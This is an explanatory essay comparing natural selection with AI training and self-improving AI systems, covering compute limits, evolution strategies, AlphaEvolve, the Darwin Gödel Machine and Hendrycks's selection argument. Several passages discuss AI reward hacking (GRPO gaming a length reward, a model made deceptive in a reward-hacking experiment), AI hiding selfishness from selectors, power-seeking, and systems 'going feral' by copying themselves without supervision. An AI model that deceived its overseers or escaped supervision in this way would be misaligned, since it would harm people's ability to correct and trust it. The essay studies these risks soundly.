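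Evolution adapted people to conditions that no longer hold. A treatment that gave people more mental energy but made them burn more calories would have been dangerous when food was scarce, but many people would welcome it today. Caesarean sections have likewise loosened the limit on the size of a baby's head. These limits apply even less to AI, which runs on electricity and isn't born.

What people want differs from what natural selection favoured, as contraception shows. Great mathematical ability may likewise be very valuable to a modern society even if it did little to help people have more surviving children. Bostrom and Sandberg note that in many modern societies people with higher IQs tend to have fewer children.

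Engineers can build things that evolution could not, because they have tools and materials it lacked. No animal has evolved a silicon chip, probably because no series of small, useful changes leads from a living cell to one. Evolution also can't easily replace an old design that has flaws. In the eyes of people and other vertebrates, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they pass through it. Octopus eyes evolved separately and have no blind spot. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this argument, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still can't do with advanced ones.

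The challenge is less of a problem for AI than for human enhancement. A drug acts on a body whose parts have evolved to work together, so improving one function may damage another. AI developers aren't altering a brain, so they avoid this risk, but they also can't rely on the brain's design.

However, some trade-offs may be inherent in intelligence. A mind that considers more possibilities might take longer to act, or see more patterns that aren't there. If such drawbacks eventually outweighed the benefits, they would limit machines too.

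Differences between people suggest that the average brain is well short of any such limit. The most gifted mathematicians have brains that use roughly the same power as everyone else's and that passed through the same kind of birth canal. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, which means that size accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in ability (0.33 squared). Machines have also gone far beyond the best human players of chess and Go. These facts don't show how much better than people a machine could become at planning research or judging its results, but they count against a general limit at the human level.

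### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a problem that has nothing to do with bodies. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models of such growth, an AI needs 7.5 months to become twice as intelligent. Before the end of the 18th month it is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and the curve then heads towards infinity. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect slower growth:

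- **Good ideas get harder to find.** US regulators approved over 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- **One bottleneck can hold up everything else.** If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a program but can't speed up the rest, the whole program becomes at most ten times faster.
- **Physical limits get in the way.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes chips harder to cool.
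- **More computing power brings smaller gains in performance.** In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential growth in computation has produced only linear improvement.

Thorstad argues that the first problem would also affect AI systems doing research, even if they worked faster and remembered more than people, because the difficulty lies in the research problems themselves. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. A better angler will catch more of the remaining fish, but they are still harder to catch than the first ones were.

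But returns can diminish without growth slowing, as Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity fell 18-fold over that period, so the last doubling took about 18 times as much research as the first. On average, each doubling took about 15 per cent more research than the one before.

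Now suppose AI did the research, and each doubling of computing power doubled the amount of research it could do. The effort required for each doubling would grow by only 15 per cent, so each would take about 57 per cent as long as the one before. Progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

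The calculation leaves out factories, experiments and power stations, which don't double when the number of researchers doubles. An AI could design a better chip in an afternoon, but people might still need years to build the factory to make it. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is therefore harder to answer than his point about ideas.

Thorstad's argument about performance depends on the choice of scale. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores, so a steadily rising rating means that the odds of winning rise exponentially. Thorstad also invited his opponents to find a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, since it has recently grown about tenfold a year, close to the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective computation that Crox found. But nobody knows whether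 finishing a task ten times as long takes ten times as much intelligence, or what "ten times as much intelligence" would mean.

Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument is strongest against rapid progress to machines as far above people as people are above mice, but an AI could be superhuman without going nearly that far.

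### Electricity, chips and sunlight

Scarce oxygen may have delayed the evolution of large animals, but the Earth now limits computing through the energy and materials available. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up 17 per cent in a year. This is an average of 55 gigawatts, or about as much power as 2.8 billion human brains use. It is also 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity, based on the total of 28,200 terawatt-hours given in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres do many things besides AI, but those focused on AI used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than the year before.

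In November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*), up from its April projection of 950. The new figure is about 3 per cent of the 33,600 terawatt-hours the agency expects the whole world to use that year.

Greater efficiency has not stopped this growth. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But people are using AI more, and for tasks such as generating video or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. The agency thinks shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment make very rapid growth less likely before 2030, but it says demand could exceed its projections afterwards.

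These shortages may ease, so they are weak evidence of how far computing could eventually go. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation describes as a rough note, estimates how much improvement is still possible.

Forethought estimates the limit on energy efficiency from the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase a bit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. It assumes that one FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes about 10 erasures, so a perfect computer could perform 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so efficiency could improve about three-million-fold, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

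Forethought estimates how far chip production could grow from how much more energy AI chips could use. It puts AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and assumes that this could grow 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 per cent, and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase, which Forethought rounds down to about 5 orders of magnitude. Collecting all the Sun's energy in space would add about 9 more.

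The brain is far from the limit on energy efficiency. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about five times Forethought's figure for current chips but only about 1/600,000 of the maximum. Erdil assumed that real systems use at least 10,000 times as much energy as the Landauer limit, and if that holds for future chips, they could improve only about 300-fold. Forethought also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current kind of chip has room for about a 200-fold improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory get around the limit, but nobody has made it practical for large-scale AI.

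The energy assumption is even more extreme. The world's electricity use averages about 3.2 × 10^12 watts, and 3,000 times that is about 10^16 watts. To supply that much, solar panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight reaching them into electricity would have to cover about half the Earth's surface, most of which is ocean. Panels on 1 per cent of the land would supply about 17 times the world's current use.

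| | At Forethought's limits | With more cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of chips | 3,000,000 times higher | 200 times higher |
| AI's share of electricity | 100 times higher | 100 times higher |
| World electricity supply | 3,000 times higher | 17 times higher |
| Total AI computing | 9 × 10^11 times higher | 340,000 times higher |

The difference matters for the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. By Forethought's figures, the AI chips of early 2025 could perform at most 1 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP a year. If all the AI computing on Earth ran at its physical limits, it would perform 10^41 FLOP in a few weeks. Under the cautious assumptions, it would take 100,000 years or more. A forecast that extends recent growth in computation to 10^41 FLOP in the early 2050s therefore assumes extraordinary progress in both chips and energy. Developers may never be able to perform as much computation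 as evolution used.

If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, the AI chips of early 2025 could already match the arithmetic of at least 30 million brains. A 340,000-fold increase would bring that to about 10 trillion, or more than a thousand for every person alive. Arithmetic alone doesn't make a machine intelligent, but a shortage of it is unlikely to keep AI at the human level. Forethought also thinks better software could increase what developers get from their chips by about 12 orders of magnitude. This is its least certain estimate, because nobody knows how efficiently a system could learn.

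### Planetary boundaries

Computing on this scale could do serious environmental damage long before it reached a physical limit. One per cent of the Earth's land is about 1.5 million square kilometres, nearly the size of Mongolia. Researchers often judge such damage using the planetary boundaries framework, which the Earth scientist Johan Rockström and his colleagues proposed in 2009.

The framework covers nine processes that help keep the Earth in the fairly stable state of the past 11,700 years, during which people developed farming and cities. For each process, researchers choose one or more measurable quantities and set a level they consider safe. For example, one boundary for climate change is 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, and the level is now above 420. Crossing a boundary means the risk of serious and possibly irreversible change is rising, but not that collapse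 is imminent.

In September 2025, the *Planetary Health Check* from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research judged that people had crossed seven of the nine boundaries: climate change, the loss of living nature, land use, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, synthetic substances, and ocean acidification. Only the ozone layer and the amount of fine particles in the air were still within the safe range.

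Computing adds to several of these pressures. Data centres use water for cooling, and chip factories use fluorinated chemicals that last a very long time in the environment. Their effect on the climate depends on where their electricity comes from. Kitson reports that the IEA expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70 per cent by 2030. By then, natural gas is expected to supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for large data centres in the United States, renewable sources about 70 per cent in the European Union, and coal nearly half in China.

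The total is still small. In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would emit about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or about 2 per cent of the electricity sector's emissions. Roughly half of what people emit stays in the air, so this would raise the concentration by about 0.02 parts per million. Emissions from all sources have recently raised it by 2 to 3 parts per million a year.

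The planetary boundaries are limits for environmental safety and don't imply a limit on intelligence. None of the nine measures computation, and people have already crossed seven of them. If governments enforced the boundaries, they might restrict gas-fired data centres or the land available for solar farms, which could slow the growth of computing. But a developer with a better algorithm could still build a more intelligent system using the same electricity.

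## Whether gradient descent and natural selection search in the same way

The argument that evolution sets an upper limit on the computation needed to build AI and the warnings about AI systems' aims both depend on comparing training to natural selection. The mathematics partly supports this comparison, because under certain conditions natural selection moves a population, on average, in the same direction as gradient descent would. But real populations often don't meet those conditions, and the two methods need very different amounts of work to find the direction.

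### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Call the trait *z*, and let *w* be an individual's relative fitness, which is the number of offspring it leaves divided by the population's average. Then:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the effect of selection. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The rest of the equation covers changes between parent and offspring. Δ*z* is how much the trait in an individual's offspring differs from the trait in that individual, and E is an average over the population that gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

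Suppose half of a population is 180 centimetres tall and leaves 10 per cent more offspring than average, while the other half is 160 centimetres tall and leaves 10 per cent fewer. The covariance between height and relative fitness is 1 centimetre, so selection alone would raise the average height from 170 to 171. If all the offspring grow up 1 centimetre shorter than their parents, the other term is −1 and the average stays at 170. In Godfrey-Smith's exception to Lewontin's three conditions, a difference between parents and offspring cancels the effect of selection in the same way.

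The Price equation is true of any population because it only rearranges the definition of an average. The biologist Steven Frank (2012) calls it a mathematical equivalence, and it can't predict which traits will raise fitness. Queller (2017) nevertheless suggests in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* that it is the most fundamental theorem in the field, partly because it is simple.

The older result that usually gets that title is Ronald Fisher's, from 1930. It follows from Price's equation if the trait is fitness itself, *f*, and offspring inherit it exactly:

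change in average fitness = Var(*f*) / average of *f*

Var(*f*), the variance in fitness, measures how much fitness differs between individuals. It is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. For example, if half a population leaves two offspring each and half leaves four, the average is 3 and the variance is 1, so average fitness rises by 1/3, to about 3.33. The rise stops when everyone has the fittest variant that was present at the start.

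The theorem does not hold when there is mutation. Harris (2026) derives both results in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* and points out that most mutations reduce fitness, so they lower the average while selection raises it.

### From selection to a slope

The covariance in Price's equation equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits relative fitness against the trait. Biologists call this version the Lande equation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, notes that most learning algorithms also update their parameters by multiplying a slope by something that sets the size of the step.

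Turning the best-fit line into the gradient that a network would follow takes some assumptions:

- Each variant has a fixed fitness, *F*(*x*), that depends only on its own traits.
- The traits vary continuously, as height does.
- Mutations are very small and equally likely in every direction.
- Each offspring has one parent.

Suppose a parent with trait *x* has many offspring with traits *x* + *m*, where the mutations *m* average zero and have a standard deviation of *s*. Over such a short distance, fitness is almost a straight line, so *F*(*x* + *m*) is about *F*(*x*)(1 + *gm*), where *g* is the slope of the logarithm of fitness at *x*. (The logarithm comes in because selection depends on ratios. Doubling everyone's fitness would change nothing.)

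Selection counts each offspring in proportion to its fitness, so the average mutation after selection is the average of *m*(1 + *gm*). The average of *m* is zero and the average of *m*² is *s*², which leaves:

expected shift = *s*² × *g*

The same holds for every trait, so the population's average moves in the direction that raises log fitness fastest. Gradient descent would make the same move if its error were minus the log fitness and its step size were *s*².

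For example, let log fitness be −*x*²/2, which peaks at zero and has slope −*x*. At *x* = 2 the slope is −2. If the mutations have a spread of 0.1, *s*² is 0.01 and the expected shift is −0.02, a small step towards the peak. If the mutations follow a bell curve, the exact shift is −0.0198.

The typical mutation in this example is about five times as large as the shift. If only one offspring survives, it will be closer to the peak than its parent about 58 per cent of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Gradient descent on the same curve would move by −0.02 every time.

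In practice, gradient descent is noisy too, because developers compute the slopes from a random batch of examples at each step, but its noise has a different pattern from that of mutation. If two weights have matching slopes in every example, every batch pushes them the same way, whereas random mutations would change them independently. The equivalence therefore holds for the average direction and little else about the path.

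### Where the equivalence fails

Fitness is rarely fixed, because it depends on what other organisms are doing. When males are scarce, parents who have sons tend to have more grandchildren, so sons become more common until the advantage disappears. The population settles at a mixture of males and females instead of climbing to a fitness peak. Something similar can happen when a program trains by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did, but not in ordinary pretraining, where the text to be predicted stays the same whatever the network does.

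The straight-line approximation is inaccurate for large mutations. With a spread of 1 instead of 0.1, the formula gives an expected shift of −2 in the example, which would reach the peak, but the exact shift is only −1. A large mutation can also carry a lineage across a dip in fitness that would stop a method following the local slope.

With sexual reproduction, the result still holds if all genes eventually mix through the whole population and mutations are too small to affect one another's value. But real genes often affect one another, and recombination keeps breaking up genes that work well together, so it favours genes that are useful in many different combinations. Gradient descent has no such effect, because it adjusts all the weights of one network together without swapping any with another network.

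A population can also split between two peaks. Gradient descent that started exactly at the lowest point between them would stay there, because the slope is zero, while an asexual population would spread out and climb both. Over time, evolution tests many designs at once in separate species, but a training run normally follows a single network.

Even with fixed fitness and no sex, selection doesn't always favour the highest peak. Harris describes an effect called "survival of the flattest", in which a population on a lower, broader peak outgrows one on a tall, narrow peak because mutation soon scatters the narrow peak's offspring into places where they do badly, while most offspring on the broad peak remain fit. Suppose fitness depends on two traits, and one peak allows ten offspring per parent but is only as wide as a typical mutation, while another allows five but is ten times as wide.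 By Harris's formula, the population on the tall peak multiplies by about 3.8 each generation in the long run, and the one on the broad peak by 4.5. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. Gradient descent with small steps would climb whichever peak it started on.

### How much a generation can learn

Natural selection gets its information only from which individuals survive and reproduce. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky considers two parents with 16 children. If the population stays the same size, only two of the children, or one in eight, can survive and reproduce. Each halving counts as one bit, so selection provides three bits per generation, spread over every gene.

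The physicist David MacKay reached a very different figure for species that have sex. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right bits. If mutation is the only source of variation, a population gains at most about one bit per generation. With recombination it can gain about √*G* bits, because a child can inherit good mutations that arose in two different parents. Without sex, the lineages carrying those mutations would have to compete. Sex also raises the number of copying errors a population can tolerate from about one per genome per generation to about √*G*.

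Over the 300,000 or so generations since the human and chimpanzee lines split, one bit per generation comes to less than 40 kilobytes. At about 77,000 bits per generation, the square root of the human genome's roughly six billion bits, the total would be larger than the whole genome, so the bound would hardly limit anything. Yudkowsky's argument that only a limited number of useful changes separate people from apes is therefore much stronger under the lower rate.

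Critics of MacKay's model object that real genes don't each add a fixed amount to fitness. This is a reason to doubt that real species gain information at his higher rate, but it doesn't establish the true rate.

Gradient descent gets far more information from each step than natural selection does. For the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, one step computes a slope for every weight, giving the direction in which to move it. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, two to run the network and four for backpropagation, so finding all the slopes takes about three times as much computation as running the network once. Changing the weights slightly one at a time and measuring each effect would take 70 billion runs.

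Buckman concludes that backpropagation is a vastly more efficient way to calculate the update that natural selection makes on average. But backpropagation needs a network whose output changes smoothly with its weights, so that the slopes exist. Natural selection can work on anything that leaves more or fewer copies of itself.

### Estimating a slope from random variations

Engineers have a family of methods, called evolution strategies, that find a direction without calculating any slopes. The version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used on language models repeats four steps:

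1. Make several copies of the model and add different random noise to all the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Rescale the scores so that their average is zero.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its score, average the results, and move the original model's weights a little way in that direction.

The model moves towards the copies that do better than average and away from the others. Unlike organisms, none of the copies survive into the next round, which starts from a blend of all of them.

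The curve in the earlier example shows why this works. Copies at 2.1 and 1.9 would score −2.205 and −1.805. The scores differ by −0.4 over a distance of 0.2, which gives a slope of −2, as calculus does.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, proved that the average update approaches the true gradient in very large networks if the noise is small enough. With too much noise, the update can grow without limit. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, compared the two directions in small blocks of a real language model, each with 256 weights. The average over 8,192 random directions pointed almost the same way as the gradient from backpropagation, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. (A value of 1 would mean that they were identical.)

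That was 32 random directions for every weight, which would take more computation than anyone could run for a whole model. Kaya and Hashemi show that, when fitness changes linearly with the weights, the squared error of the estimate divided by the squared length of the gradient is roughly the number of weights divided by the number of directions. For a model with seven billion weights and 30 copies, the error would be about 15,000 times as long as the gradient.

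### Evolution strategies on language models

It is therefore surprising that Qiu and colleagues succeeded with only 30 copies. Earlier experiments had used a thousand or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, on a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

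They compared the results with those of two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has a model write a group of answers to each problem and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of puzzles each one solved. The GRPO figures are for the better of two group sizes.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
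|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. Every method used the same number of scored attempts. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution strategies run, so the comparison, if anything, favored reinforcement learning. However, it covers only one kind of puzzle.

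A small population is probably enough because success depends on only a few of the billions of directions in which the weights could move, so errors in the other directions do little harm. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning has this property. But gradient descent had already given the models most of their ability during pretraining. A population of 30 can adjust a model that can already do arithmetic, but producing such a model is a much larger task.

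Sarkar and colleagues tested the harder case by training a small language model from scratch. To make huge populations practical, they built each copy's noise from two narrow matrices of random numbers. For a 4,096-by-4,096 block of weights, each copy needs about 8,000 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Their largest population was 1,048,576 copies.

With that many copies, the model predicted text slightly better than a standard network of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation with the same batch size (3.40 bits of error per character-sized unit, compared with 3.58), but training it took about 180 times as many hours of computing. A population of two did far worse.

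Their model used only whole numbers and had no smooth functions for backpropagation to work on. This partly answers Lin's worry that today's methods can't reach some of the designs that evolution could. Developers can search among designs that backpropagation can't handle, but on this evidence doing so takes much more computation, even for a tiny model.

Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models. Given the same hardware and time, their method brought a model with 1.5 billion weights to 35 per cent on Countdown, while GRPO brought it to 23 per cent. A model with 14 billion weights improved from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7 to 33 per cent on the 2025 one. They did not compare these results with GRPO because it needed too much memory at that size.

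In September 2026, Kaya and Hashemi reduced the computation needed for evolution strategies. The earlier software tested each random direction twice, once forwards and once backwards. Theirs tested it once and compared its score with the average of the other copies. In the same running time, this raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 71 to 79 per cent on school mathematics problems and from 45 to 53 per cent on a harder set. These results compare two versions of evolution strategies, so they do not show a lead over reinforcement learning.

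They also found that quadrupling the amount of noise cut the average reward by 70 to 100 per cent in their smaller models. They constructed a function on which the form of noise that takes less compute pushes a model away from a peak it has already reached, although on simple curves like the one in the example it gives exactly the right direction.

Some tasks suit evolution strategies because the score depends on several outputs together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to train a model to judge whether it knows an answer. The score compares the model's answer with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Such a score is awkward for a method that learns from one example at a time.

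### The same direction, different models

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model only for giving answers of the right length. GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols. A small penalty for drifting from the original model did not stop this, but larger penalties did. Evolution strategies never produced such strings in their tests, even with no penalty.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because the method rewards a neighbourhood of similar models, though they say they still lack direct evidence. A trick that works only with exactly the right weights fails in most of the noisy copies, so it earns little reward. This is the survival of the flattest again, and it would make evolution strategies more like natural selection than gradient descent in one important respect.

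In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi and colleagues (2026) found that evolution strategies made small models lose more of their earlier abilities than GRPO did. GRPO left about 95 per cent of the weights almost untouched, while evolution strategies changed far more of them and by larger amounts. But in the answer-length experiment, evolution strategies changed a larger model's behaviour only about half as much as GRPO did for a similar reward. The amount of forgetting may depend on the model's size or the task, and these experiments don't settle which. Hoy and colleagues also found that the two methods can reach similar accuracy through quite different changes to the weights.

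These differences support the common complaint that the comparison with evolution predicts nothing specific about training methods. Any method that takes small steps, uses only nearby scores and treats every direction alike will follow the gradient on average, because the gradient is the only direction those scores can reveal. Frank's formula covers natural selection, ordinary gradient descent and Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent that also uses the slopes from earlier steps. Adam usually trains networks much faster than ordinary gradient descent and can arrive at solutions with different properties, but their shared resemblance to evolution doesn't help a developer choose between them.

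People who defend the comparison draw broader expectations from it. Both processes keep whatever raises the score now, and neither can plan for a benefit that appears only later. Both also select designs by their results, so they can favour one that gets good results for the wrong reasons. This fits Soares's point that selection for reproduction did not make people want to reproduce above all else.

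The equations give that point only limited support. They describe how traits or weights change, not what aims the resulting animal or model will have. We can't infer how often AI training will produce unintended aims from the fact that two searches head in the same direction, especially when two ways of fine-tuning the same model can differ in whether it learns to cheat.

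## What happens when selection acts on AI systems themselves

Some AI systems literally undergo selection, whereas training a network only resembles natural selection. Engineers run programs that make variants of other programs, test them, copy the best and discard the others. Customers and companies also select when they keep using one model and abandon another. Some researchers fear that this kind of selection will favour selfish, power-seeking AI.

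### Programs that improve programs

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on problems where a computer can score the answer. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out its steps:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidates.
2. The system picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into prompts.
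3. Language models read the prompts and propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
5. The top-ranked programs that work correctly go into the database, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The system also keeps some variety in the database, for example by letting separate groups of programs develop apart.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that, on more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources.

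Another discovery cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses, by 1 per cent. AI is therefore already speeding up the training of its successors slightly. If algorithms triple in efficiency every year, as Crox found, a 1 per cent saving equals about three days of progress.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied selection to coding agents, which are language models together with the tools and instructions they use to edit software. A "Gödel machine" is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested the changes instead.

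The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks one, usually a high scorer with few descendants. That agent studies the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The modified agent joins the archive if it can still edit software.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test that uses real Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. These changes also helped a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks with the original agent's code and 59.5 per cent with the evolved code.

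The archive was important because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. Natural selection would tend to eliminate such variants, but an archive can keep them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each new agent replaced the last, the results were worse.

The agents could not change their underlying language model or the rules for choosing parents. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

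Later systems have gone further. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports raising an agent's score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, while an earlier method with the same budget reached 77.9 per cent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a 30 per cent cut in one kind of DNA-sequencing error and a circuit design that Google built into its next AI chips. On an electricity-grid problem, a neural network found workable solutions in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

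### Why this is not blind search

Mutations are random, but a language model proposes changes after learning from an enormous amount of human code and mathematics. Zhang and colleagues' run needed only 80 new agents, whereas Baum estimates that at least 10^30 creatures have lived on Earth.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Each run lasted 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only four to six generations removed from the starting one. For each of 36 points where a run had set a new best score, the researchers gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, yet its new programs typically reached 76 per cent of the original score. Most of the gain therefore came from what the model could derive from the prompt rather than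 from one rare variant.

The systems still wasted much of their effort. About 30 per cent of the lines they added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. Some of what looked like invention was just numerical tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method, using 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

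People guide the selection too. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals and the scores that would lead it to valid solutions.

These successes are therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be for blind selection to produce intelligence. They better support the other half of Shulman and Bostrom's argument, that engineers can search far more efficiently than evolution did, but only for searches that start with a model trained on human knowledge and work on problems where a program can score the answer.

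### Hendrycks's argument from competition

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI whether or not anyone sets up an evolutionary program. He starts by arguing that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: there are many AI systems and they differ, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later systems. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, describes and criticises his argument.

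Hendrycks then argues that selection usually produces selfish creatures. Animals mainly help relatives or those likely to return the favour, and he doubts that either condition will hold between people and far more capable AI systems. He expects competing companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to whichever agents work best, and he expects those agents to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". AI generations are much shorter than animal ones, so he thinks this could happen quickly.

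Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but reply that dog breeding does too. Dog breeding has made many breeds friendly, because a dog that bites people will often have no puppies. The traits that selection favors depend on who or what does the selecting.

They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. These include how accurately offspring copy their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own traits, as opposed to luck. Four others separate AI development from typical evolution in nature:

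| | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Undirected mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate design |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From parents only | Also from rival companies and older systems |
| What decides which variants spread | Survival and reproduction, with nobody choosing | Developers, customers and regulators |

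The last row matters most to their argument. Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction, and people still decide which AI models to build, release and retire. Boudry and Friederich therefore see no reason to expect selfishness by default. They accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could deliberately select systems for lethality.

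Hendrycks could answer that no single breeder is in charge and that competition may force developers to accept traits none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite commercial and national rivalry, because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. But they concede that AI differs from both, because it has so many uses that regulators can't easily list the ways it might fail, and because even its developers understand little of how it works inside.

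A capable AI might also work out what people are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already have to be selfish to do that. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and selecting against it.

This works better as an answer to Hendrycks than as reassurance for developers, because training can make a model deceptive without competition between models, as it did in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment. The trait would then persist unless market selection removed it.

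Both sides consider it dangerous for AI systems to copy themselves and compete for computing power without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and consider the danger grave. But they think that even then, highly intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

### Harris's tree of designs

In April 2026, Harris, whose derivation of the Price equation appeared earlier, published a mathematical model of AI systems that design their own successors. Each possible program is a point on an endlessly branching tree, and each has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors. Development in this model goes only one way, and a single step can change almost everything, whereas mutations in DNA are small and roughly reversible.

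People do not control what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power to give its descendants. That allocation is the program's fitness. A design with a fitness of 2 doubles its share of computing power relative to a design with a fitness of 1.

Nothing in this set-up makes fitness rise. If every program on the tree designs a slightly worse one, average fitness falls forever, because people have nothing better to choose. High fitness now does not guarantee lasting success either. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's line is twice as large as B's after one generation, the same size after two, and half as large after three. Harris shows that long-run success depends on how well a program's descendants keep designing their own descendants.

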